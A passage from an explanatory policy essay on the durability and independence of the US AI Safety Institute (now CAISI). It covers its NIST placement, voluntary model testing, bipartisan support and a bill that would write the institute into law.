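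Several things about the institute stayed the same, which supports the view that the danger is exaggerated. It is still in NIST, still tests models through voluntary agreements and still works with its British counterpart. According to *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)* on Longterm Wiki, a largely AI-written reference site, the institute's consortium had more than 280 members by the time of the 2025 change and carried over after it. The partnership with Scale produced its benchmark despite two changes of name and at least three changes of director. The unanimous committee vote and the letters from Budd and Khanna suggest that politicians of both parties would resist closing the institute.

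The institute's survival is good evidence that it can last, though it has been through only one change of administration. Companies and other governments also want to know whether it will publish a finding that embarrasses the White House or an American developer, and its survival is weaker evidence of that. If Burns lost the post because of his former employer, political considerations have already determined who runs the tests.

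Being able to change quickly also has advantages. In 2025, soon after DeepSeek's models drew attention to Chinese models, the institute began evaluating them without waiting for a new law or contract.

Under the bill, Congress would have to repeal or amend the law before an administration could close the institute, and the institute's basic tasks would no longer depend on a plan that only recommends them. But a law that creates an office does not guarantee it a permanent director, enough staff or permission to publish, and a legally protected institute with $10 million a year could still do very little.
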